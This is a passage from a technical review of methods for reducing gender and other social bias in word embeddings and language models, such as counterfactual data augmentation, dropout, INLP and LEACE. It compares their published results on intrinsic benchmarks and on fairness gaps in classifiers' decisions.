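A debiased embedding should still be able to complete analogies such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to what?" Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested this with 506 analogies about family and gender. On Gigaword, the error rate was 9.3 per cent for the untreated vectors and 27.1 per cent for the best version of projection. On Wikipedia, the rates were 8.7 and 18.8 per cent. CDA and CDS had slightly lower error rates than no treatment, although the difference was not always significant on Wikipedia.

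General benchmarks can miss this damage. The 506 analogies are part of a set of 19,544 for which researchers usually report a single score, and 18 more errors per hundred on the 506 would lower that score by only about half a point.

The analogy test is better evidence that projection does harm than that swapping is safe. After a thorough swap, "nephew" and "niece" occur in nearly identical contexts, so their vectors are close together. Analogy tests normally exclude the words in the question as answers, so "niece" is the nearest remaining word to "nephew". An embedding could therefore pass even if it had almost lost the distinction between the two words.

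All the treatments scored close to the untreated vectors on a benchmark of human similarity ratings. On Gigaword, the correlation with the ratings was 0.385 for the untreated vectors, 0.395 for two-component projection and 0.380 for names-based CDS. The raters may share the stereotypes that debiasing removes, so a slightly lower correlation does not necessarily mean the vectors are worse.

### CDA and dropout in BERT

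Research then moved to contextual models, at the time BERT and its relatives. In 2020, Webster and colleagues compared CDA with dropout, which sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each training step, usually to keep the network from memorising its training data. They reasoned that dropout also disrupts how BERT links words in a sentence, and so might weaken gender associations. Unlike CDA, dropout needs no word list or edited text.

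For CDA, they pretrained the larger BERT from scratch on original and swapped sentences. For dropout, they trained the finished model for another 100,000 steps on Wikipedia, raising the dropout rate from 10 per cent to 15 per cent in some parts of the network and 20 per cent in others.

They then measured whether the models relied on gender in coreference resolution and in a similarity task, where a model rates how close "A nurse is walking" is to "A man is walking" and to "A woman is walking". The table shows the correlation between the models' choices and the share of women in each job, where zero means no gender effect.

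| Measure | BERT-large | With more dropout | With CDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, correlation with gender | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Similarity, correlation with gender | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Coreference, accuracy (F1) | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Similarity, accuracy (correlation with human ratings) | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

CDA barely lowered accuracy, while dropout lowered it on coreference and made it unstable on similarity. But dropout reduced the average number of gender-dependent completions after a first name from 3.4 to 0.7. CDA, whose word list did not cover names, hardly changed this number. Neither method reduced the gender effect in a test on real biographies.

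The reported benefit of dropout is probably somewhat too high, because Webster and colleagues tried several settings and reported the one with the lowest gender correlations. They also do not report a model given the same extra training at the normal dropout rate, so some of the change may come from the extra training. In ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, both methods reduced the gender correlations in coreference and similarity, but gender-dependent completions after first names became slightly more common (3.1 originally, 3.9 with dropout and 3.7 with CDA).

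CDA and dropout also made BERT more resistant to relearning the associations. As the models trained on the similarity task, the gender correlation rose along with accuracy, but it stayed lower in the two treated models than in the original. This is an advantage of changing the model itself rather than its outputs, although the experiment did not include a projection method.

### Five methods on the same benchmarks

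Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, compared methods of both kinds on BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. To test counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) and dropout, they trained the finished models further on Wikipedia. INLP and Sent-Debias project gender out of sentence vectors. Self-Debias runs the model a second time with an added statement that the text discriminates against people, then lowers the probability of words that this statement makes more likely, leaving both the data and the vectors unchanged.

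The table gives their results for gender. SEAT is a version of WEAT for sentences. Its score in the table is the average effect size over six tests, where 0 is neutral. For StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, 50 is neutral.

| Method | SEAT, BERT | SEAT, GPT-2 | StereoSet, BERT | StereoSet, GPT-2 | CrowS-Pairs, BERT | CrowS-Pairs, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.620 | 0.113 | 60.28 | 62.65 | 57.25 | 56.87 |
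| CDA | 0.722 | 0.480 | 59.61 | 64.02 | 56.11 | 56.87 |
| Dropout | 0.765 | 0.476 | 60.66 | 63.35 | 55.34 | 57.63 |
| INLP | 0.204 | 0.119 | 57.25 | 60.17 | 51.15 | 53.44 |
| Sent-Debias | 0.434 | 0.251 | 59.37 | 56.05 | 52.29 | 56.11 |
| Self-Debias | – | – | 59.34 | 60.84 | 52.29 | 56.11 |

On these scores, the projection methods look clearly better than CDA for gender, but their advantage on SEAT comes partly from the similarity between what they remove and what SEAT tests. INLP is trained to remove whatever distinguishes sentences with male words from sentences with female words, and SEAT measures associations with the same kind of sentences.

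The ranking also changes for other groups. For race, INLP raised BERT's CrowS-Pairs score from 62.33 to 67.96, while CDA lowered it to 56.70. In GPT-2, CDA reduced the SEAT effect for race from 0.448 to 0.139, and INLP left it at 0.447. Meade and colleagues judged Self-Debias the strongest method because it improved the stereotype scores of both BERT and GPT-2 for gender, race and religion. But Self-Debias works only when a model generates or scores text, so it cannot correct vectors for use in another program.

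The results for dropout raise a doubt about what CDA contributed. In GPT-2, the two methods had almost the same effect on SEAT:

| SEAT effect in GPT-2 | Original | CDA | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.113 | 0.480 | 0.476 |
| Race | 0.448 | 0.139 | 0.162 |
| Religion | 0.376 | 0.138 | 0.134 |

Dropout does not change the text, so the similar results most likely come from the further training on Wikipedia that the methods share. These figures are therefore poor evidence for or against swapping words. Görge and colleagues later found the same problem with Llama.

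### Doubts about the benchmarks

Meade and colleagues were cautious about their own rankings. The original GPT-2 showed no statistically significant gender bias on SEAT, which they took as a reason to question the test, not as a sign that the model was unbiased. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 items on religion, so one item can change the score by almost a full point. On that set, Sent-Debias moved GPT-2's score from 62.86 to 35.24, well past the neutral score of 50.

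Meade and colleagues also tested whether the methods had damaged the models by measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. Sent-Debias gave GPT-2 its best StereoSet score for gender but more than doubled its perplexity, from 30.2 to 65.5. INLP raised perplexity to 42.5, CDA to 35.3 and Self-Debias to 31.9. In BERT, CDA improved the equivalent measure, probably because of the extra training on Wikipedia. After further training for a set of standard language tasks, the treated models did about as well as the originals.

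Later comparisons do not settle how the methods rank. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2025) reports that CDA and dropout both lowered SEAT scores in English BERT, but Meade and colleagues found that both raised them. Dropout had mixed effects in models trained for Maltese.

In *GRADIEND*, Drechsel and Herbold (2025) compared a larger set of methods on seven models, including two versions of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. They ranked the methods on StereoSet and SEAT for each model and averaged the ranks, with higher scores being better. For gender, INLP scored 0.67, Sent-Debias 0.60, CDA 0.44, LEACE 0.36, dropout 0.30 and no treatment 0.17. CDA followed by INLP scored 0.75, higher than either alone, which suggests that the two approaches can complement each other. The comparison is not quite even because they did not run CDA or dropout on the Llama models, and ranks don't show how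 large the differences between methods are.

LEACE did worse than INLP despite its stronger mathematical guarantee. That guarantee covers what a linear probe can detect in the vectors, not which sentences the model rates as more likely. LEACE may have done worse because it changes the vectors as little as possible, while INLP removes many more directions and so probably alters the model's word choices more.

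Drechsel and Herbold's own method, GRADIEND, uses the signals that normally guide training to find the weights that affect gender, then changes those weights directly. Combined with INLP, it ranked highest, at 0.88. They also used GRADIEND to make one model that deliberately favours women and one that favours men. These scored 0.36 and 0.32, both above the original model and about level with LEACE. Since deliberately biased models outranked the original, a better rank on these benchmarks is weak evidence of less bias.

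For race and religion, no method produced a statistically significant improvement on SEAT. For race, the untouched models tied for the best SEAT rank.

### Swapping text from the start

Meade and colleagues, like Drechsel and Herbold, applied CDA after the model had learned its associations. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, also tested it from the start of training. A BabyLM is a language model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child has encountered by the age of 13. Training one takes about 30 GPU-hours, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

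The first experiment applied the same post-hoc methods to BERT and two already trained BabyLMs. The bias score averaged StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and the performance score averaged three tests of grammar and world knowledge. Sent-Debias, gender-focused INLP, and further training with CDA or CDS reduced bias in all three models. Race-focused INLP harmed performance without reducing bias. Dropout had a weaker effect. Further training with a penalty for stereotypes reduced bias the most, but it also reduced performance the most.

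Next, they used CDA to train BabyLM, which takes less compute to train, from scratch. CDA made the corpus 59 per cent larger, so they trained a control model on a corpus with the same number of randomly chosen, unchanged sentences added. Performance initially fell equally in both models, but the copied sentences reduced bias only slightly, while the swapped ones kept it clearly lower. Results were similar across four random seeds. This experiment is better evidence for swapping than the comparisons of finished models, because it separates the effect of balance from the effect of more text.

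A second experiment removed toxic and hateful sentences, which made up 3.39 per cent of the corpus. This reduced bias significantly, but removing the same number of harmless sentences did not. When Llama 3.3 rewrote the toxic sentences instead, bias fell surprisingly little, possibly because the rewriting added Llama's biases.

The findings are less certain to apply to larger models. Trhlik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.981 between how BERT and the cheaper BabyLM responded to debiasing. They calculated it using the weighting of bias and performance that makes the two models agree most, which tends to overstate agreement when, as here, only a handful of methods are compared. They recommend exploring methods on BabyLMs and then checking the promising ones on larger models.

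### Does it matter when the model sees balanced text?

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, compared CDA before and after pretraining by measuring how easily a probe can read gender from a model's vectors. They used a method from Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, which measures how many bits it takes to send someone a list of labels when the recipient already has the vectors. It works as follows:

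1. Send the first few labels without using the vectors, which takes one bit each for two genders.
2. Train a probe on the labels sent so far, and use its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so confident, correct predictions are cheap.
3. Add the new block to the training data, retrain the probe and repeat until all the labels are sent.

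Compression compares the total with the cost of sending every label without the vectors:

$$\text{compression} = \frac{n \log_2 K}{L_{\text{online}}}$$

Here n is the number of labels, K is the number of classes and $L_{\text{online}}$ is the total number of bits from the three steps. A higher value means gender is easier to read. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar print the fraction inverted, but their numbers and interpretation fit this version.

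Unlike accuracy, the method takes account of how much data a probe needs. In one of Voita and Titov's tests, a probe predicted randomly assigned word tags more accurately than real parts of speech (96.3 compared with 93.7 per cent). But sending the random tags took 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the real ones, because the probe had to memorise them.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar applied the measure to 396,347 biographies. The table gives their results for the last layer of BERT-large, with two stereotype benchmarks for comparison. The bits per 1,000 biographies are calculated from the compression values.

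| Model | Compression of gender | Bits per 1,000 biographies | StereoSet combined score (100 is ideal) | CrowS-Pairs (50 is neutral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT-large | 23.08 | 43 | 63.99 | 55.34 |
| CDA in pretraining | 11.98 | 83 | 70.59 | 53.82 |
| CDA after pretraining | 20.34 | 49 | 69.14 | 56.87 |

CDA nearly halved the compression when the model saw swapped text from the start, but reduced it by only about an eighth when the text was introduced later. Both versions change the data and differ only in timing, so comparing them does not show that changing data works better than transforming vectors. Part of the difference may come from retraining itself, since a model pretrained with higher dropout and no swapped words also had lower compression than the original, though not as low as with CDA.

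Gender is still very easy to predict even at the lowest compression figure. A probe that was equally confident about every biography and right 99 per cent of the time would need about 81 bits to encode 1,000 gender labels, compared with about 45 bits if it were right 99.5 per cent of the time. Nearly halving the compression therefore corresponds roughly to a fall in accuracy from 99.5 to 99 per cent.

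A representation can also reveal gender without encoding a stereotype. Biographies normally refer to their subject as "he" or "she", and a model that represents the text accurately should encode which. The benchmarks support this distinction. CDA after pretraining barely changed the compression, but it improved the combined StereoSet score almost as much as CDA in pretraining did. It slightly worsened the CrowS-Pairs score.

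Zakizadeh and Pilehvar separately tested a method they call orthogonal projection on the smaller BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. They attribute it to Kaneko and Bollegala, whose Context-Debias is a form of further training. Neither this method nor CDA after pretraining reliably made gender harder to detect across the models' layers. On the benchmarks, CDA did better in BERT-base (a combined StereoSet score of 72.98 versus 66.00), while orthogonal projection did better in RoBERTa-base (69.19 versus 63.59). None of the study's experiments compared projection with CDA applied during pretraining on the same model.

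### How associations move inside the model

In *A Representation-Level Assessment of Bias Mitigation in Foundation Models*, Nizhnichenkov, Nair and colleagues (2026) examined whether male and female terms are equally close to an occupation, a narrower question than whether gender can be read from the vectors. They compared BERT-large with the version Webster and colleagues had trained with CDA. After training both to shortlist job candidates, they measured the similarity between the vectors for gender terms and occupations. They did the same for Llama 2 and its chat version, which developers had trained further with human feedback.

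The table gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of similarity scores for male and female terms. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they do not overlap.

| Comparison of male and female terms | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, "HR" | 0.260 | 0.129 |
| BERT, "plumber" | 0.520 | 0.160 |
| Llama 2, male-dominated jobs, same sentence | 0.223 | 0.167 |
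| Llama 2, female-dominated jobs, same sentence | 0.258 | 0.151 |
| Llama 2, male-dominated jobs, next sentence | 0.092 | 0.078 |
| Llama 2, female-dominated jobs, next sentence | 0.049 | 0.084 |

The gap narrowed in five of the six cases and widened in the other, where it also became statistically significant. This fits the view that CDA changes a model's internal associations as well as its outputs. But the statistic measures the size of a difference, not its direction. In the original BERT, "plumber" was closer to "female" than to "male", the opposite of the stereotype, so a smaller gap for that word does not mean a stereotype weakened.

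The result for Llama 2 is weaker evidence about debiasing, because the chat version differs from the original in many ways unrelated to gender. Nizhnichenkov and colleagues did not test a projection method or determine whether the smaller gaps lead to fairer decisions.

### The methods side by side

The table combines results from several studies, so differences between its rows are approximate. For language models, the direct bias column covers association tests and stereotype benchmarks.

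| Method | What it changes | When | Direct bias | Indirect bias | Cost to useful information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing | Word vectors | After training | Falls slightly more than with swapping | Gendered clusters largely remain | More errors on legitimate gender analogies |
| Plain CDA, word vectors | Text | Before training | Falls on Gigaword, hardly on Wikipedia | Gendered clusters largely remain | No clear loss found |
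| CDS with names, word vectors | Text | Before training | Falls | Clusters weaken, but a classifier still recovers gender for 88.9% of words on Wikipedia | No clear loss found, though the analogy test may miss blurred gender distinctions |
| CDA in pretraining, language models | Text | Before training | Falls, mainly for the words swapped | Clustering untested; gender less readable but still easy to recover | Almost no loss of accuracy |
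| CDA as further training | Text, and through it the model's weights | After pretraining | Mixed, and hard to separate from extra training | Clustering untested; gender almost as readable as before | Small and variable |
| INLP and Sent-Debias, language models | Sentence vectors | After pretraining | Usually falls for gender, mixed for race and religion | Clustering untested | Worse text prediction, especially in GPT-2 |
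| Dropout | A training setting | During or after pretraining | Mixed | Clustering untested; effect on readable gender inconsistent | Some loss of accuracy at high rates |

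## Whether corrected representations lead to fairer decisions

Most of the comparisons so far measure a method's effect on the vectors, or on a language model's preferences between sentences. Employers and website operators care more about decisions, such as which applicants a program shortlists or which posts it removes. Measures of bias in the vectors or the pretrained model, such as WEAT, are called intrinsic, and measures of bias in the output of a system built for a task are called extrinsic. In text classification, a better intrinsic score often does not lead to a better extrinsic one, partly because the training data for the task add their own bias.

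### The gap in true positive rates

A classifier's true positive rate for an occupation is the share of people in that occupation whom it labels correctly. The gap is the difference between the rates for women and men:

$$\text{Gap}_y = P(\hat{y} = y \mid y, \text{woman}) - P(\hat{y} = y \mid y, \text{man})$$

Here y is the true occupation and ŷ the predicted one. In the 100 invented biographies from earlier sections, 32 of the 40 engineers are men and 8 are women. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 28 of the men and 5 of the women as engineers. The rates are 87.5 and 62.5 per cent, so the gap is −25 percentage points. If the classifier labelled two more of the women correctly, the gap would close, but its accuracy over all 100 biographies would rise by only two points. Overall accuracy can therefore be high while the gap is large.

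The gap can be zero even when the classifier correctly identifies different numbers of men and women. With the two extra women, it would correctly identify 28 male engineers and 7 female ones. The gap measures only whether the classifier is wrong more often about one group, assuming the labels are correct.

### Hard debiasing made the gap wider

Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, tested hard debiasing on this measure. Bolukbasi had led the original work on the method. They used 397,340 short biographies from the web, each with one of 28 occupations, and trained a neural network to predict the occupation from GloVe vectors, which stayed fixed during training. They compared four versions:

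- ordinary GloVe vectors;
- ordinary vectors, with words such as "she" and "Mr" deleted from the biographies;
- vectors after hard debiasing;
- vectors after "strong debiasing", which neutralises every word, including "he" and "she", and also equalises the gendered pairs.

They then trained a second classifier to predict the person's gender from the network's final internal vector. The table gives the average size of the gap across the 28 occupations, ignoring its direction.

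| Version | Accuracy on occupation (%) | Gap (points) | Accuracy on gender (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GloVe | 81.8 | 9.1 | 86 |
| Gendered words deleted | 80.4 | 7.0 | 68 |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7 | 11.9 | 88 |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7 | 6.9 | 66 |

Hard debiasing widened the gap by almost a third. Prost and colleagues think it did this by making the gendered words easier to pick out. About 95 per cent of the words in a biography are neutral, and their small gender components act as noise, which hard debiasing removes.

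Suppose a biography has 20 words. One is a pronoun with a gender component of 0.6 for "he" or −0.6 for "she", and the other 19 are neutral words whose gender components vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. The pronoun shifts the average gender component by 0.03, while the neutral words shift it at random by about 0.04, so the sign of the average gives the wrong gender about a quarter of the time. Hard debiasing sets the 19 neutral components to zero but keeps the pronoun's, so the sign is always right.

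The real biographies showed a similar pattern. The gender components of men's and women's biographies overlapped heavily when averaged over all words but were clearly separate when averaged over gendered words alone. This probably explains only part of the result, because the network does not just average its input and could already detect the pronouns. Gender could be identified from its final vector only slightly more often after hard debiasing. Prost and colleagues also give no margins of error, so the tiny difference between strong debiasing and deleting words is weak evidence that either works better.

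Strong debiasing needs both of its steps. Neutralising every word without equalising, much as Dev and Phillips do, left a gap of 10.3 points, which is worse than no correction. Equalising alone left a gap of 8.0 points. A likely reason is that "he" and "she" also differ outside the gender direction. Together, the two steps give both pronouns the same vector, so the network receives the same input as if one shared word replaced them throughout the biographies. The most successful vector correction in this experiment thus amounts to editing the task's text, and unlike deletion it hardly reduced accuracy.

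Removing more directions also narrows the gap, but it reduces accuracy more. *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (2022) applied INLP to fixed BERT vectors for a similar set of biographies. The gap fell from 16.7 to 13.5 points, and accuracy fell from 82.2 to 79.5 per cent. A score that counts every occupation equally fell further, from 76.0 to 71.4, which suggests that accuracy dropped more for the rarer occupations.

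### Whether intrinsic and extrinsic measures move together

One experiment with one method cannot show whether WEAT is a useful guide in general. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, by Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, compared WEAT with decisions across hundreds of trained models. To get a wide range of bias levels, they made word2vec and fastText vectors both less and more stereotyped than normal, either by removing some stereotyped or anti-stereotyped sentences from the corpus before training or by applying Attract-Repel after training. Attract-Repel moves chosen pairs of word vectors together or apart. To reduce bias, it pulls "she" towards "analyst" and pushes it away from "housekeeper", and to increase bias it does the reverse.

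They then trained systems on the fixed vectors for coreference resolution in English and for hate-speech detection in English and Spanish. The extrinsic measures were the gaps in true positive rate and in precision, which is the share of a system's positive answers that are correct.

No relationship between WEAT and the gaps held across all conditions. In coreference, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with both gaps for word2vec and none for fastText. In English hate-speech detection, its correlation with the gap in true positive rates was positive after changes to the vectors and negative after changes to the corpus, so the two cancelled out. In the Spanish systems, WEAT had no positive correlation with bias against women in any condition. Even the direction of a bias could depend on the embedding algorithm. Before any changes, precision on English hate speech was 10 points higher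 for attacks on men than on women with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left out hard debiasing because they expected it to change WEAT without changing the clusters of words or the decisions. Their result is therefore evidence against relying on WEAT, whichever remedy a developer uses, but it provides little evidence about projection.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the two kinds of metric had been measuring different biases. The usual WEAT word lists cover subjects such as mathematics and the arts, whereas WinoBias, the coreference test, covers jobs such as physician and secretary. They repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings, taking the WEAT words from the task's own dataset. The table shows the range of correlations between WEAT and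 the gaps in decisions.

| WEAT word lists | Coreference, gender | Hate speech, gender | Hate speech, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |
| Taken from the task | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

With matching words, WEAT predicted bias in coreference well. But Katô and Miyao also used the matching lists, with similar words added, to make the embeddings more or less biased. In the first row they had altered words about careers and school subjects, so there was little reason for decisions about physicians and secretaries to change. The high correlations therefore support only the narrower conclusion that correcting the words a task depends on can affect both measures. Even then, a gap of about 0.1 in the F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, remained when the vectors' WEAT score was zero.

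Matching words did not help with hate speech detection. Whether a tweet is hateful depends on the whole sentence, and a hateful word can occur in a harmless one. WinoBias tests whether a system links a pronoun to a job, which is closer to what WEAT measures.

Results for language models also depend on the choice of data. Earlier research had found a strong correlation between how easily gender can be read from a model's vectors and how biased its decisions are. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found no correlation when the vectors and the decisions were measured on different datasets (r² = 0.025). *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) reports that one version of WEAT correlated strongly with bias on the biographies and that CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly, but it compared only five models.

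### Correcting a language model before fine-tuning

Developers usually adapt a pretrained language model to a task by fine-tuning, which trains it further on labelled examples. Tokpo and colleagues tested whether corrections made before fine-tuning persist after it. They compared BERT and ALBERT models pretrained with CDA, trained further with Context-Debias, or corrected with Sent-Debias. They fine-tuned each model on the biographies and, to detect toxic comments, on the Jigsaw collection of online comments.

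Even the intrinsic measures gave conflicting results. On BERT, Context-Debias greatly improved an association test similar to WEAT but did worse than no correction on a test of word probabilities. Sent-Debias had the opposite results. A linear probe could still classify words as stereotypically male or female. After Sent-Debias in ALBERT, the probe was almost as accurate as before but much less confident.

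A correction gives little protection if it only lowers a classifier's confidence when predicting gender from the vectors. If it shrinks a gender signal from ±1 to ±0.01, a later layer can recover the original by multiplying by 100. Fine-tuning will produce such a weight if the signal helps to predict the labels.

None of the three corrections significantly narrowed the gap in true positive rates. Changing the task data did, whether Tokpo and colleagues deleted gendered words or added copies of the examples with names and gendered words swapped. Combining CDA in pretraining with swapped copies in the task data produced the smallest gaps. An earlier study of abusive-language detectors, which they review, also got its fairest results by combining debiased word vectors with swapped task data.

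Sent-Debias did better on another extrinsic measure, counterfactual fairness, and was the only one of the three corrections to improve it significantly. Counterfactual fairness is how much a prediction changes when someone swaps the gendered words in a biography. Sent-Debias acts on the vector for the whole text, close to where the classifier makes its decision, which leaves less room for later layers to bring back the gender signal.

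### How the task's own data bring in bias

The biographies used for fine-tuning usually mention gender, which helps to predict occupation. Suppose that, apart from gender, the text of every biography in the invented collection fits engineering and other jobs equally well. A classifier that ignores gender does best by never answering "engineer", which classifies 60 of the 100 people correctly. One that labels all men as engineers and all women as something else classifies 32 men and 42 women correctly, or 74 people. Fine-tuning therefore favors the second classifier, however neutral the original vectors were.

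Fine-tuning can undo an earlier correction to a model's vectors, because it normally adjusts all of the model's weights. Keeping the vectors fixed prevents this, but the model can still learn a biased pattern directly from words such as "she".

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested the "bias transfer hypothesis", the theory that social biases from pretraining carry over into the fine-tuned system. They found that reducing bias in the pretrained model may not help after fine-tuning, and that curating the task data is more promising. But they also found that pretraining still matters, since simple changes to how often words occur together in the task data had no effect on a model that was already pretrained.

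*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that the reduction in bias from early correction can carry over to a new task. The study first fine-tuned a model on one or more tasks with a bias penalty, then replaced the final layer and fine-tuned the model on a new task without the penalty. The results may be more encouraging than those of Tokpo and colleagues because the model learned to make fairer decisions on a related task, whereas Context-Debias and Sent-Debias adjust only the geometry of a model's vectors.

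### Balancing the task data

The most direct remedy is to resample the task data so that gender no longer helps to predict the label. Subsampling does this by discarding examples. In the invented collection, it could keep 8 engineers of each gender and 18 men and 18 women from other jobs, which would remove 48 of the 100 biographies. Oversampling repeats examples instead, for instance by using each female engineer's biography four times.

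Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, compared these methods by fine-tuning RoBERTa on the biographies. They computed the gap in true positive rates for each occupation, then correlated the gaps with the share of women in each job. A correlation near zero means that the errors do not follow the stereotype, although they may still be large. They also measured how easily a probe could read gender from the model, using Voita and Titov's compression measure, where a higher score means easier. They then retrained only the last layer of the fine-tuned model, which turns vectors into decisions, and kept the rest fixed.

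| Task data | Compression of gender | Correlation after fine-tuning | Correlation after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Gendered words deleted | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Discarding biographies until the genders were equally represented had by far the strongest effect on decisions. But it hardly changed how easily gender could be read from the representations, and most of the bias came back when the model was given a new last layer. The total gap in false positive rates fell from 0.08 to 0.03 and then returned to 0.08. The model still contained the information about gender but had stopped using it. This matters much more when a developer passes the model on for others to adapt than when it is deployed unchanged. Oversampling made gender easier to read, perhaps because the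 model was trained on the same few people many times.

Swapped copies had a more lasting effect in coreference resolution, where the F1 gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences fell from 6.6 points to 2.3 and rose only to 3.7 with a new last layer.

How well swapping works also depends on how the gap is defined. Suppose a classifier recognises 9 of 10 female nurses and 6 of 10 male ones, a gap of 30 points. If swapping "he" and "she" in all 20 biographies changes none of its answers, the pronouns are not the cause. The men may describe their work differently, for instance by mentioning service as an army medic. *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (2024) calls the difference in results between actual men and women the statistical gap, and the effect of swapping words in the same text the causal gap. Fine-tuning with swapped copies brought the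 causal gap close to zero for every occupation but did not significantly reduce the statistical gap. Tokpo and colleagues reported a better result for swapping, but the two studies may have swapped different words and names.

In the same study, the ALBERT model that Webster and colleagues had pretrained with CDA had larger gaps of both kinds than an ordinary ALBERT fine-tuned on swapped text.

### Mixed results in hate-speech detection

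A hate-speech detector can treat a group unfairly by flagging its members' harmless posts or by missing attacks on those members. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured both problems in *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*, using 83,077 tweets with information about their authors and 44,671 with information about their targets. They applied hard and soft debiasing to word2vec, fastText and GloVe vectors, and kept the vectors fixed while training the detectors.

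Neither method consistently reduced unfair flagging of posts by women or non-white authors. For missed attacks, the results varied with the embedding, the method and the group. Only two changes were statistically significant, and both were for the worse. With word2vec vectors, each method made the detector more likely to miss attacks on women relative to attacks on men (p = 0.041 and 0.042). Sun and colleagues tested 18 such changes, and about one would be expected to reach this level by chance, so these results are only weak evidence of harm.

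The intrinsic scores also conflicted with one another. Soft debiasing of the word2vec vectors improved a measure of the distance between gendered and neutral words from 0.813 to 0.896, where 1 is ideal, but worsened a measure of stereotyped analogies from 0.147 to 0.212, where 0 is ideal. Across all the detectors, though, better intrinsic scores went with fewer missed attacks on minority groups relative to the comparison group. Sun and colleagues conclude that such scores can predict this kind of bias if a developer picks the right one for the group. The comparison covers only nine sets of vectors for gender and nine for race, so the pattern needs testing on more.

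### Where linear erasure helps

Post-hoc correction has worked much better when the unwanted property is the source or language of a document. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, applied LEACE to ten text-embedding models, which turn a document into one vector. Programs use these vectors to find similar documents or sort them by topic, but documents from the same source often end up together whatever they are about.

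Suppose the first entry of a vector represents language and the second represents the subject of a court case. A German summary of case A is (0.8, 0.6), an Italian summary of the same case is (−0.8, 0.6), and a German summary of case B is (0.8, −0.6). The German summary of A has a similarity of −0.28 to the Italian summary of A and 0.28 to the summary of B, so a search using the German summary of A returns the wrong case. Without the first entry, the similarities are 0.36 and −0.36, and the search returns the Italian summary of A.

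On real summaries of Swiss court decisions, the multilingual model E5-large ranked the matching German or Italian document first 17.5 per cent of the time before erasure and 82.6 per cent afterwards. Erasing the source also helped all ten models sort newspaper articles, bills and executive orders by topic. Fan and colleagues tested two models on unrelated search and similarity tasks and found no loss of quality.

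Several conditions favour erasure here. A search compares the vectors directly, so no later classifier learns to use the information that erasure leaves behind. Language also accounted for much of the variation between documents, and erasure helped more where a single direction accounted for a larger share of that variation (a correlation of 0.79). The language of a summary has little to do with which case it describes, whereas gender is correlated with occupation in the biographies.

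The method needs a label for every document, and it did not help when news articles came from dozens of sources with only a few articles each. Fan and colleagues also mention earlier work in which erasing language had mixed results for search, possibly because short queries behave differently from whole documents. They did not test social bias, so the result does not show that erasing gender would make a search for job candidates fairer.

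### Whether a bias score predicts harm

The weak link between scores and decisions raises the question of what the scores measure. *Taking a Step Back*, a doctoral dissertation (van der Wal, 2026), treats a model's bias as a hidden property that appears in unfair treatment or can be used to predict it, much as psychologists treat a personality trait. A test of such a property must be reliable, giving similar results when repeated or slightly reworded, and valid, measuring the intended property. Many bias benchmarks have not passed these checks. Van der Wal's example is the documentation for Google's Gemma 1.0, which lists CrowS-Pairs scores of 45.82 and 51.33 for two sizes of the model and describes the safety results as within acceptable thresholds, but does not explain how Google set them.

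Bias can also do harm without affecting a decision. Van der Wal distinguishes unfair allocation of jobs or loans from representational harm, such as stereotyped pronouns in machine translation. Over millions of uses, such output can affect what people regard as normal. On this view, a stereotype in a model's output can be worth correcting even if it never changes a hiring decision, though a developer still needs a valid way to measure it.

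Newer models can also contain associations that don't affect their decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight language models with Chilean surnames, some typical of the country's elite. In one set of prompts, the models estimated a person's social status from the surname. In another, they scored candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid who had identical qualifications but different surnames.

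Seven of the eight models gave elite surnames significantly higher status than common ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the largest difference, 62 percentage points, but scored candidates nearly the same whichever kind of surname they had. Llama 4 Maverick had a difference of only 7 points and slightly preferred elite candidates (by 0.095 standard deviations). Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decisions was 0.201.

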